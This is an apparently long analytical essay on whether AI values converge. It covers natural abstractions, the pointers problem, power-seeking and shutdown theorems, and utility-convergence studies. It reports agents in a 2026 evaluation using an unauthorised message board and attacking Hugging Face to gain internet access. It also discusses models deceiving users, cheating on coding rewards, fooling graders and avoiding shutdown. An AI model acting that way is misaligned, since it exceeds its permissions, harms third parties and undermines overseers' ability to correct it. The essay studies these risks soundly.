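Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*. The exact positions of a tree's cells don't affect anything far away, because noise drowns out their effects, but a few broader facts about the tree do. A natural abstraction summarises the information that matters far away, and it doesn't depend much on what counts as far. Networks can't track every molecule, so they have to rely on such summaries. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that these summaries come from the world itself, and that many kinds of learner, including people, arrive at roughly the same ones.

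A later, more exact version looks for a *natural latent*, a hidden variable Λ that meets two conditions. For a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, they are

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) ≈ P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), and Λ ≈ f₁(X₁) ≈ f₂(X₂).

Given Λ, each part carries almost no further information about the other, and an observer can work out Λ from either part alone. The category "oak" nearly meets both conditions. A botanist who knows that a tree is an oak learns little about its acorns from its leaves, and she could have identified it from either. Variables that meet these conditions can be translated between learners with different models of the same data. The mathematics covers only such variables, and it does not establish whether "good" is one of them.

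Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

A network might still learn what people care about more easily than how much they care about each thing. The two sisters who disagreed about the job abroad both have the concepts of family and independence. A network could learn these concepts from their letters, but it would find that the sisters weigh them differently, and neither weighting would be more accurately called "human values" than the other.

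Yudkowsky doubts that an AI's concepts would match ours where it matters. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement about AI to this point and gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right. If he is, even an instruction such as "look after people" might not translate faithfully into the AI's concepts.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up. "Easy to understand", for example, depends on effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. He puts human values in this group. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, argued that an AI would need such concepts anyway to predict people. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict students' mistakes, and people trying to explain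 their values are a bit like those students. This is a good reply for language models, which learn by predicting what people write, but a weaker one for a system that learns by acting in a world without people.

### Alignment by default

If a model has the right concept, training might make that concept its goal without anyone having planned it. Wentworth's argument goes as follows:

1. A model trained to predict acquires a simple representation of human values.
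2. Developers then train it on data about what people want. These data are only a proxy for human values, because they also depend on how the developers collected them.
3. The data are so noisy that they fit real human values as well as they fit the proxy.
4. The model can score well by using the concept it already has, so its goal becomes human values.

The last step resembles the earlier argument that pointing to an existing concept takes few extra weights. The third step is the weak one.

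Suppose one parcel in a thousand goes missing, and the grader, who sees only a photograph of the doorstep, again rewards the robot for leaving an empty box in its place. In 100 deliveries, there is a 90% chance that no parcel goes missing, in which case the rewards fit the goal of doing what was asked and the goal of pleasing the grader equally well. In 10,000 deliveries, about ten parcels go missing, and training starts to favour a robot whose goal is to please the grader.

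The data therefore have to be good enough to identify what people want but too poor to reveal how the grading works. Wentworth says there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. Larger training runs would narrow any range that does. And since a language model already knows about graders, the proxy may be as easy to identify as what people want.

He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the model has the right concept. Multiplying that by the 70% chance he gave of the model having the concept yields 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He halved that estimate for the long term. Developers could improve the odds by trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want, but this would also favour systems that only appear to. Even if the approach worked, nobody could be sure that it had.

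By 2024 Wentworth had stronger doubts about training. In the discussion below *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he and Yudkowsky agree that current machine learning can't reliably make an AI pursue a goal its builders choose, even if the AI has a suitable concept. One of Wentworth's hopes is a technique he calls retargeting the search, in which engineers would find the part of the system that searches for plans and aim it at the concept themselves.

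### The pointers problem

Better grading would catch the empty boxes but not harms that no grader can see. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what he wants by showing him snapshots of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the AI already considers the genocide important enough to show him, he will probably rank that world about as high as one without a genocide, although he would prefer the world without it.

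People care about the state of the world, *z*, but they can only judge it from what they observe, *o*. Their feedback is therefore an estimate,

F(o) = Σ P(z | o) U(z),

where U(z) is how much they would value the state if they knew about it. Suppose a woman values a peaceful world at 100 and a world with a hidden genocide at −1,000, and she thinks 1% of the worlds that look like the snapshot hide one. She scores it at 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 89, whether or not this world is one of them. An AI that maximises her scores would choose the world with the genocide if its snapshots looked slightly better. As *the pointers problem distilled* explains, such an AI optimises people's estimates of what they value, and suffering that nobody can see doesn't lower those estimates.

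Some values also concern things that exist only in a person's own model of the world. If Margaret wants her late husband's spirit to be at peace, an AI whose world model contains no spirits can represent her belief, but it has nothing for her goal to refer to.

A language model may well represent both what is good for people and what they would approve of, because people write about both. Where the two differ, training on feedback favours what people would approve of.

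### Moral categories in a network's activity

Researchers have found some moral concepts inside language models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven models from four families, each before and after post-training. They looked for five categories from moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

The researchers wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios for each category, plus a set about breaches of mere convention, and recorded the model's activity at the end of each scenario. They subtracted the average activity for the comparison scenarios from the average for the care scenarios to get a direction, **v**, that stands for care. To score a new text with activity **h**, they calculated **v** · **h**, which is high if **h** points the same way as **v**.

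The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had sorted into the same categories. In all seven models that had not yet gone through post-training, all five directions separated the posts modestly, with average gaps in scores of about 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at whichever layer separated the posts best. Post-training strengthened some categories and weakened others. It made care much more distinct in one Llama model, while in one Qwen model all five categories became less distinct. The models had these categories before anyone trained them to be assistants, which supports the first step of Wentworth's argument.

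Yu and colleagues also changed the activity, replacing **h** with **h** + α**v** as the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the answers moved roughly in proportion to α, expressing more concern for the category when α was positive and less when it was negative. The directions therefore affect what a model says about morality.

But a direction that separates cruelty from bad manners shows what a text is about, not necessarily how the model would weigh cruelty against a broken promise. The trickster's brain would presumably distinguish the same five categories. In principle, changing α would also work equally well on a model that cares about cruelty and on one that only plays characters who do. The experiments measured answers to questionnaires, not what these models would do with access to Margaret's bank account.

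### Davidad and Alfour

The researcher known as Davidad, a programme director at the British research funding agency ARIA, has made the strongest recent claim that language models understand goodness. He debates it with Gabriel Alfour, who wants AI progress to slow down, in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026).

Davidad believes that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models went from mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. He used to think that superhuman ability would bring superhuman morality, but game-playing programs such as AlphaZero changed his mind because they became brilliant strategists without any morality. He still thinks a system can be highly capable without being moral. But he now believes that the most efficient way to build a capable system in practice involves learning almost all human concepts and making them more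 coherent, and that this makes alignment much easier.

He develops the argument in another dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad). Engineers who started with a random network and used only rewards would find it almost impossible to specify rewards that led to goodness. Human writing contains far more information, so a model that has learned from it starts post-training close to goodness. Davidad expects further reflection and self-improvement to bring it closer still. He puts the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he considers unacceptable.

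Davidad doesn't claim that models reliably act on what they have learned. In his conversation with Vals, he distinguishes between models learning a concept, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone tries to stop them. He tells Alfour that models often try to deceive their users. He blames this partly on hostile instructions from the companies that deploy them and partly on training on coding tasks, which has rewarded cheating. He compares the models to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam.

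Alfour denies that anyone, human or machine, has found a natural abstraction of good. If someone had, he would expect it to help answer questions such as which constitutions are strictly better or what to do about abortion. He finds that models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt. He also thinks it is easier for a model to learn what people mean by goodness than to learn what goodness is.

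Alfour and Davidad discuss what success would look like by comparing morality to integration in calculus. Alfour says that if the two were alike, morality would have an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems. Davidad answers that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and he counts the rule of law and the rights to life and property as similar early solutions. Alfour replies that these rights have so many qualifications that we clearly don't understand them. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032.

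Davidad's evidence is hard for anyone else to check. He thinks question-and-answer tests don't capture the concept at all, but that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience with language models can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour objects that so many hours of conversation also change the person's judgement. There is more public evidence from experiments in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task made it behave badly in general. Davidad takes this as a sign that models have a general concept of good and bad. If he is right, the same experiments show that a little training can make a model with that concept behave badly.

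Even if Davidad is right, his "good" may not be what Wentworth means by human values. Davidad tells Vals that human culture is a good starting point but far from the destination, and that he doesn't want recognisably human systems to keep control of the future. Models could converge on goodness in his sense and still do things that most people would reject.

### Sharks, dolphins and toasters

Models could agree with people about goodness without having found anything natural in Wentworth's sense. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies, although their ancestors were very different, because both needed to swim fast. But the similarity also depends on their having backbones. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same water and look nothing like either. Under the *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, learners similarly come to share a concept when they face similar data and pressures, and the concept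 may change if the design or the training does.

An image classifier's concept of an apple matches ours on ordinary photographs, but can differ on images found by a deliberate search. Someone can search for faint noise that, when added to a picture of an apple, makes the classifier confidently label it a toaster. A program can also search for the image that the classifier scores highest as an apple, and the result may not look much like an apple to us.

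Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once, which made them much harder to fool. The changes that did fool them also made sense to people. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. Human-like concepts of clouds and mountains therefore depended on the network's design as well as on the photographs.

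A concept of goodness might depend on how the species that holds it lives. Human morality probably developed in a species living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and intelligent creatures that lived like ants might have a different morality. Models that learn from human writing inherit the human version. They could agree with us about lying, theft and cruelty in every ordinary case and still disagree with us about a plan that no person has ever had to judge.

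### Data made by people

Representational convergence also may not make alignment easier at all. The networks that researchers compare have similar designs and have mostly learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. Their representations could be similar for these reasons, whether or not they capture the structure of reality. Adding medical scans and satellite images would make the training data more varied, but people also built the scanners and satellites and decided where to point them.

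Another reason comes from physics, where a single description may not work at every scale. In a gas, temperature is the average energy of moving molecules, but this definition doesn't fit a gas of light particles. Treating light as rays works until the rays come to a focus, where it predicts infinite brightness and physicists need further concepts. A network that learned from data at every scale might therefore end up with a patchwork of descriptions, and another network might divide it up differently.

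Both points count against the claim that networks are discovering the one true picture of reality. They weaken the claim that models learn human values less, since people's writing is where we would expect to find those values. But they imply that the agreement depends on how companies happen to train their models. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments, or by trial and error against automatic scoring, would be less likely to use concepts that people recognise. Methods that find moral categories in today's models might then stop working.

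### Ten plans in a million

Testing ordinary cases can't distinguish a concept that models robustly share with us from one that only matches ours on those cases. Suppose a model scores a million plans for how good they are, and so does a panel of people who know all the consequences. They agree on all but ten. The model gives those ten 100 points and the people give them −100, while the best of the other plans gets 90 from both. If researchers check 1,000 plans at random, they have only a 1% chance of including any of the ten. But an agent that picks the plan the model scores highest will pick one of the ten every time.

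Researchers could test whether a concept of good is shared even in extreme cases by having one model search for the plan that best fits its concept, then having people and separately trained models rate that plan. If the concept is robustly shared, all of them should rate the plan highly, however long the search runs. If they agree only on ordinary cases, the ratings will rise at first and then fall as the search finds plans that only the first model rates highly.

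The models that act as judges should differ in design and training data, since otherwise they might all share a flaw. People can only judge what they see, so the researchers would have to tell them about any hidden harm, or plant some harms themselves and check whether the model's concept includes them.

Researchers need a different test to find out whether a model acts on a concept it has learned. They can ask the model whether a certain plan would be fraud and then, in a separate session, give it the chance to carry out the plan for a reward when nobody seems to be watching. A model that calls the plan fraud and then carries it out understands fraud as well as a con artist does, but that understanding doesn't stop it from committing fraud.

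The result could still be hard to interpret. One reader of the dialogue between Davidad and Alfour also worries that a model may know what good means and not care, but points out that language models can't always tell a real situation from a hypothetical one. A model that commits fraud in a test may be playing a villain in what it takes to be a story. Training it never to play villains would rule out this explanation, but developers have a reason not to, because a model that can't imagine how a fraudster thinks is less useful to people trying to stop fraud.

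## Subgoals and cooperative norms that many final goals lead to

Ada wants to drive to the bakery and Ben to the harbour, but if their electric cars are low on charge, both will go to the same charging station first. An observer who stopped watching there might conclude that they wanted the same thing.

Agents with different final goals pursue the same instrumental goals because they act in the same world, where the same means help with many ends. This is called *instrumental convergence*. An accurate world model contributes to it, since a robot with a poor map may not know where the charging station is or what it is for. As two agents' world models improve, the agents will more often identify the same useful means, so they can come to behave more alike even if their final goals stay as different as before.

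### A chess robot that wants money

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that intelligent systems of any design will develop certain tendencies, which he called drives, "unless explicitly counteracted". His best-known example is a robot built only to play chess. The robot needs computing resources to run its algorithms, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will try to acquire more of both. It has a reason to protect itself, perhaps by storing copies of itself in several places. Like Armstrong's self-improving agents, it also has a reason to keep its goal.

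Bostrom generalised this in the same paper as the orthogonality thesis, arguing that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. So agents' final goals could vary almost without limit while much of their behaviour stays the same.

An early objection, in *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), is that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search. A chess program, for example, searches only over moves on a board, which don't include buying a book. The objection seems right for AlphaZero but is much less convincing for a language model that can run code, send messages and spend money, because buying a book is one of its available actions.

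### Counting the goals that avoid the off switch

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea a mathematical form. A robot at a depot illustrates the argument. It can either switch itself off for good or drive out and choose a place to stay.

```
depot
├── switch off: stays off
└── drive to the street
    ├── stays at the bakery
    ├── stays at the harbour
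    └── stays at the hospital
```

We assume the robot is so patient that only its final place matters. We give the four final places rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, which can be done in 24 ways.

| Place with the highest reward | Number of orders | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| off | 6 | switch off |
| bakery | 6 | drive out |
| harbour | 6 | drive out |
| hospital | 6 | drive out |

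Driving out is best in 18 of the 24 orders. If switching off is best in an order, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the bakery, the harbour or the hospital makes driving out best instead. Each order in which switching off is best therefore has three counterparts in which driving out is best.

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If one branch contains a copy of another branch's options, then under certain conditions at least as many arrangements favour the branch with more options as favour the other.

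They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ],

where V\* is the value of the best policy from *s*. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. The street has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

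The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. In one position, going left gets Pac-Man killed by a ghost and leads only to a single "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions over the game's states, a patient player does best by staying alive, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's actual scoring.

The result assumes that the policy is optimal, the number of states is finite, and the branches are similar enough for one to contain a copy of the other. In the depot example, it also depends on the robot caring about later rewards. If the robot cared only about the next moment, it would compare being off with being on the street, and the arrangements would split evenly. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals, so having more options doesn't always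 make a route better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. But counting arrangements gives probabilities only if each arrangement is equally likely, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards.

### Shutdown in an unfamiliar city

Krakovna and Kramar address this last problem by considering only training-compatible goals, those that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In their setting, an agent enters a situation where everything it can reach is new, and it can either shut down or carry on. A robot that has moved to a second city would be an example.

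Shuffling a goal's rewards among places in the second city leaves it training-compatible. If the robot can reach *n* places that it can keep revisiting, and it is patient enough, avoiding shutdown is best for at least

n / (n + 1)

of the goals. That is 75% for three places and 99% for 99.

In this version, the shutdown state gives its reward only once, while the robot can collect a place's reward on every visit. A robot that values being off at 5 and a visit to the bakery at 1 might still do better by going to the bakery many times. The proof requires that no reward is negative, because if the robot received a negative reward for every minute on the road, switching off could be its best option.

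The proof partly answers the objection that goals are not random, because training can shape an agent's goal without settling what it wants in new places. But the proof treats every remaining goal as equally likely, whereas networks usually carry over some of what they have learned. A robot that stopped for a red button a thousand times in the first city will probably stop for one in the second, even though other responses would fit its training equally well.

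### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. An agent with several goals won't necessarily sacrifice all the others to gain the means for one.

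Thorstad thinks the theorem falls well short of establishing the third claim. In the theorem, power only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales needs that as much as any other. He also draws on Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which finds that even with randomly chosen desires, rational agents lean towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

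Another objection concerns the counting of states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If a Dreamland of 100 states replaced the off switch at our depot, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 100 of every 103 arrangements, about 97%. Either most agents would go there, which would give engineers an easy way to make them harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. The second seems more plausible, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose, which also undermines the original count.

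Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged rewards don't affect what an actual agent does. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but that doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial reply. It gives a reason training might leave some of an agent's rewards undetermined, but it doesn't show that the reward for robbery is one of them.

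These objections weaken the third claim most. Agents with different final goals can still behave alike if they all seek a moderate amount of money, information or computing power, and neither Gallow nor Thorstad denies that they might.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that instrumental convergence applies to language models. He argues that they choose steps that seem plausible in context, guided by the many values in human writing, and don't work backwards from one overriding goal. He also argues that no agent could plan that way in the real world, because there are too many possibilities. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. An agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for things as varied as termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

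This objection applies to an agent that checks every possibility, but agents can seek things that are useful for many goals without doing so. People save money because they can't list everything they might need it for. Human writing also contains many examples of people seeking money, allies and influence, so a model that follows plausible patterns could learn to do the same.

An incident in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with Heylighen's view. In an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, some tasks were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. About 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later said that the agents worked hard to get better internet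 access, often on the grounds that it might be useful to the group in general. Omohundro expected similar behaviour from his chess robot. The incident shows language models pursuing general-purpose means, but the agents were all working on similar tasks, so it doesn't test whether agents with different final goals would pursue the same means.

### Paperclips, staples and theft

Charging stations are useful to Ada and Ben whether or not anyone else is around, but some other means are useful only because there are other agents. A society whose members care only about paperclips and one whose members care only about staples would probably both come to forbid theft among their members, since a society that has to guard every coil of wire produces less of anything.

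This example comes from an argument for the *convergent morality thesis*. According to the thesis, a non-tiny fraction of possible minds would end up wanting roughly the same things if they reflected for long enough, and those things would be what people would end up considering good. This is a prediction about where reflection leads, so it doesn't require moral realism. Its proponent gives it a probability of around 75% but doesn't consider the number robust.

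The two societies give it only limited support. They agree about theft and would still disagree about every spare tonne of steel. The proponent grants that morality may be a mixture of parts that any society could derive and parts that it couldn't, but suspects that human morality has gone further. Much of it may have developed because it helped groups to have more children, yet people who reflect on it now care about things that don't serve that purpose. If so, there are three possibilities, with rough probabilities:

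| Where human reflection leads | Probability |
|---|---|
| each person ends up with significantly different values | 40% |
| many people agree, but because of peculiarities of human beings | 15% |
| people reach something that some alien minds would also reach | 45% |

The proponent gives the middle possibility a low probability because it requires human minds to be unusually similar. That seems too low, because human minds are unusually similar. They have the same evolved drives and nearly the same brains, and their common origin is an obvious explanation for their agreement.

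Conformity could also explain why people's moral views overlap. One critic of the argument accepts that people share some moral assumptions and some ways of improving on them, but thinks the overlap may be too small for full convergence. If this overlap comes from conformity, we shouldn't expect to agree with societies we have never met. People in 60 societies approve of cooperation, which makes conformity a less likely explanation for the most basic norms, but this evidence covers only human societies.

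Reflection could also make values diverge, just as two robots with the same goal could translate it differently into a new world model. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) allows that moral values could diverge in this way, but also that values which began far apart could turn out to be about the same underlying thing.

The proponent says minds with different values could also reach a common aim by striking a grand bargain. Another critic replies that such a bargain is only a compromise. If the paperclip and staple societies agree to divide the steel equally, both may keep the agreement forever, but each would still prefer to have all the steel.

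### When one side no longer needs the other

A norm that agents follow because it is useful depends on its staying useful. Suppose the paperclip society now trades with the staple society and gains 10 a year from it. It could instead seize the staple society's stores, worth 30, but the trade would then end. If it discounts each following year by γ = 0.9, honest trade is worth

10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100,

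so stealing would be foolish. Then the paperclip society automates its factories and needs almost nothing from its neighbour. Trade is now worth only 2 a year, or 20 in total, and theft is worth 30. It has the same final goal and the same knowledge of the world as before, but the norm no longer serves its goal.

| | Honest trade | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| needs its neighbour | 100 | 30 |
| hardly needs its neighbour | 20 | 30 |
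| hardly needs its neighbour, and counts stealing itself as a loss of 15 | 20 | 15 |

In the last row, the society stays honest because it also cares about honesty for its own sake. A store worth 100 would still tempt it to be dishonest, so the norm lasts only if the society cares enough about honesty.

Growing stronger doesn't always remove the practical reasons for honesty. The paperclip society may not be sure that its neighbour is helpless, or it may expect to meet a stronger society that trades only with those that have kept their word. These reasons weaken as the paperclip society becomes more certain that nobody can punish it. So when AI systems cooperate with people who can still correct them or switch them off, that is only weak evidence of how the systems would behave if people could no longer do so.

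### Means that become ends

Evolution has often turned means into ends. Heylighen describes values as *vicarious selectors*, psychologist Donald Campbell's term for internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal that spits out bitter berries can correct its behaviour without dying of poison. It dislikes the taste itself and knows nothing about fitness. Such a preference can persist after it stops being useful, and it can also mislead the animal, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous.

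Heylighen stresses that natural selection also favours competition. Animals compete for food and form dominance hierarchies, and he traces the human desire for wealth and status to the same source. So when evolution turns means into ends, those ends may not be cooperative. He doesn't expect AI systems to inherit a desire for dominance, because people select them for usefulness, which he thinks makes them submissive and inclined to flatter.

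Training can also turn means into ends. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to collect keys for their own sake, which lost them little reward while keys were scarce. Similarly, if honest dealing nearly always leads to reward, a model might come to value it for itself and stay honest when honesty no longer leads to reward. It might come to value money or access to computers in the same way.

If that happened often, instrumental convergence would make final goals more alike too. Agents trained for very different tasks would all need information, resources and other agents' cooperation, and some would come to want these things for their own sake. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from more varied situations, and he notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. But a model that can explain this may still not act on it. Varied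 training would correct an agent that wants keys for their own sake once keys become plentiful, but an agent that wants information may never meet a situation in which having more of it is a disadvantage.

### Predicting the stop without the destination

Someone who knows the map and a robot's battery level can predict that it will stop at the charging station without knowing its final destination. But if robots with different destinations are equally likely to stop there, the stop doesn't help anyone work out where a robot is going. For example, if 90% of robots bound for the bakery and 90% of those bound for the harbour stop to charge, seeing a robot charge doesn't change the odds between the two destinations. Seeing it buy a ferry ticket would reveal much more, but nobody could have predicted that purchase without already knowing something about the robot's goal.

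Developers can therefore prepare for some behaviour before they understand an agent's final goal. They can limit its spending, protect passwords and watch for attempts by the agent to copy itself or avoid shutdown, since agents with many different goals might try to do these things. How far an agent would go is harder to predict, because that depends on what else it values. Knowing that Ada and Ben both needed to charge also doesn't help predict which way either of them will turn once their batteries are full.

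## Measured similarity of values across language models

Watching a robot charge its battery reveals little about its goals, but researchers can ask a language model directly what it would prefer. They can put the same questions to dozens of models and measure how similar the answers are. In the best-known study of this kind, more capable models had more similar preferences. If that result holds up, values converge as models become more capable, much as Huh and colleagues found that representations do.

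### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some are about the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike, and others are about the model itself, such as "You receive a kayak". The researchers gave a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which ones to ask about, favouring outcomes that seemed close in value and had appeared in few questions so far.

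They then fitted a score, called a utility, to each outcome, much as Brown and Young did for the objects in their mazes. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose less poverty has a mean utility of 1.4, the kayak has 0.2, and the two variances add up to 1. The model should then choose less poverty Φ(1.2) = 88% of the time.

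Utilities fitted to a model's choices got steadily better at predicting choices left out of the fitting as models grew larger, so larger models had more consistent preferences. Circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. They sorted the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that high-scoring models were more similar to each other than low-scoring ones. They also grouped each model with the four models closest to it on MMLU. In higher-scoring groups, the models' utilities for each outcome varied less. They call this *utility convergence*.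 The main text gives the sample as 18 open-weight and 5 commercial models, though an appendix lists 28 open-weight ones for most experiments.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models agree because they learned from overlapping pretraining data. They draw a parallel with representations, suggesting that if large models come to describe the world alike, they may come to evaluate it alike too. The pretraining explanation is a hypothesis, since the study didn't vary the pretraining data. All the listed models were chat models, so post-training could also have produced some of the similarity.

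### Beliefs inside the utilities

Models can rank outcomes alike because they predict the same consequences. One of the 500 outcomes is that the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2%, and how a model rates that depends on what it predicts would follow. Suppose four models all assign a utility of −10 to a recession and 0 to everything else. Two weak models put the chance that the rise causes a recession at 10% and 80%, so they assign the rise utilities of −1 and −8. Two strong models both put the chance at 50%, so both assign it −5. The strong models agree more, although all four rate a recession as equally bad.

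Some of the measured convergence may therefore be convergence of world models. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence that models' beliefs about consequences affect their utilities. They asked models about short chains of events, in which a starting situation makes a good or bad ending more or less likely. The utilities that larger models assigned to the starting situations better fit the hypothesis that the models valued them as means to the endings. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities absurd, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

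The cosine can also count a conflict as agreement. If two models both give a high utility to "You receive $500,000", their scores match, but each favors itself as the recipient and they can't both get the money. Only outcomes that are the same whichever model is asked, such as lower poverty, test whether the models prefer the same state of the world.

The results also depend on which character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer the questions as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Utility convergence is therefore a finding about the assistant character that models play by default.

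### How steadier answers look like agreement

Small models often contradict themselves, and larger ones do so less. That difference alone makes larger models look more alike than small ones, even if their values are no closer.

Suppose two models have exactly the same values. Each score we measure is the true value plus some noise, and across the outcomes the noise varies as much as the true values do. Half of the variation in the scores then comes from the values, which means the scores have a *reliability* of 0.5. The noise in one model is unrelated to the noise in the other, so only the half that comes from the values can match, and the scores correlate at 0.5. If the models answer more steadily and reliability rises to 0.95, their scores correlate at 0.95. In general,

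measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' scores.

| True correlation of values | Reliability of each model | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

If weak models are like the first row and strong models are like the last, measured similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.76 even though the models' values become less similar.

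Noise probably explains part of utility convergence, because the same study shows that more capable models gave steadier answers. Larger models had more confident preferences and fewer circular ones. The noise in small models would also widen the spread within groups of neighbouring models, so it would distort the second measure as well as the cosine.

Researchers could correct for this by measuring how well each model's scores correlate across two rounds of questions. If two models' scores correlate at 0.76 with each other, and each model's scores correlate at 0.95 across rounds, the corrected correlation is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8. The second round should use different wording, because repeating the same wording would miss any errors it causes. Mazeika and colleagues compared different wordings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and found high correlations, but the correction matters most for the weakest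 models on their list, some of which have fewer than two billion weights.

The noise argument casts more doubt on the trend than on the similarity of the strongest models. When reliability is high, a high measured correlation must be close to the true one, so capable models from different companies probably do rank these outcomes similarly. It's less clear that weaker models ranked them differently. A very small model may also have no preferences, rather than preferences hidden by noise. Going from no values to shared values would then be a real change, but it wouldn't mean that models that once disagreed had come to agree.

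### Closer to people or further from them

Other studies compare models with people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave the driverless-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine to 75 configurations of language models, counting versions of one model with and without extended reasoning separately. The models had between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion weights (for commercial models these are estimates), and most of them judged 10,000 scenarios. For each of the nine factors, Takemoto calculated how strongly it affected a model's choices. He then measured the straight-line distance *D* between the model's nine numbers and those of the human players. With *S* as the size of the model,

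D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance between models and people by about 21%, so going from one billion weights to a trillion would roughly halve it. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Extended reasoning also brought models, especially small ones, closer to people. Release date made no detectable difference once Takemoto had allowed for size, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

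If two models are each at distance *D* from the human average, they can be at most 2*D* apart. As *D* shrinks, so does the maximum distance between them, though they could still lie on opposite sides of the average. Takemoto also noticed that large models scattered less around the trend, but he leaves open whether they are approaching a common moral profile or have only become more consistent.

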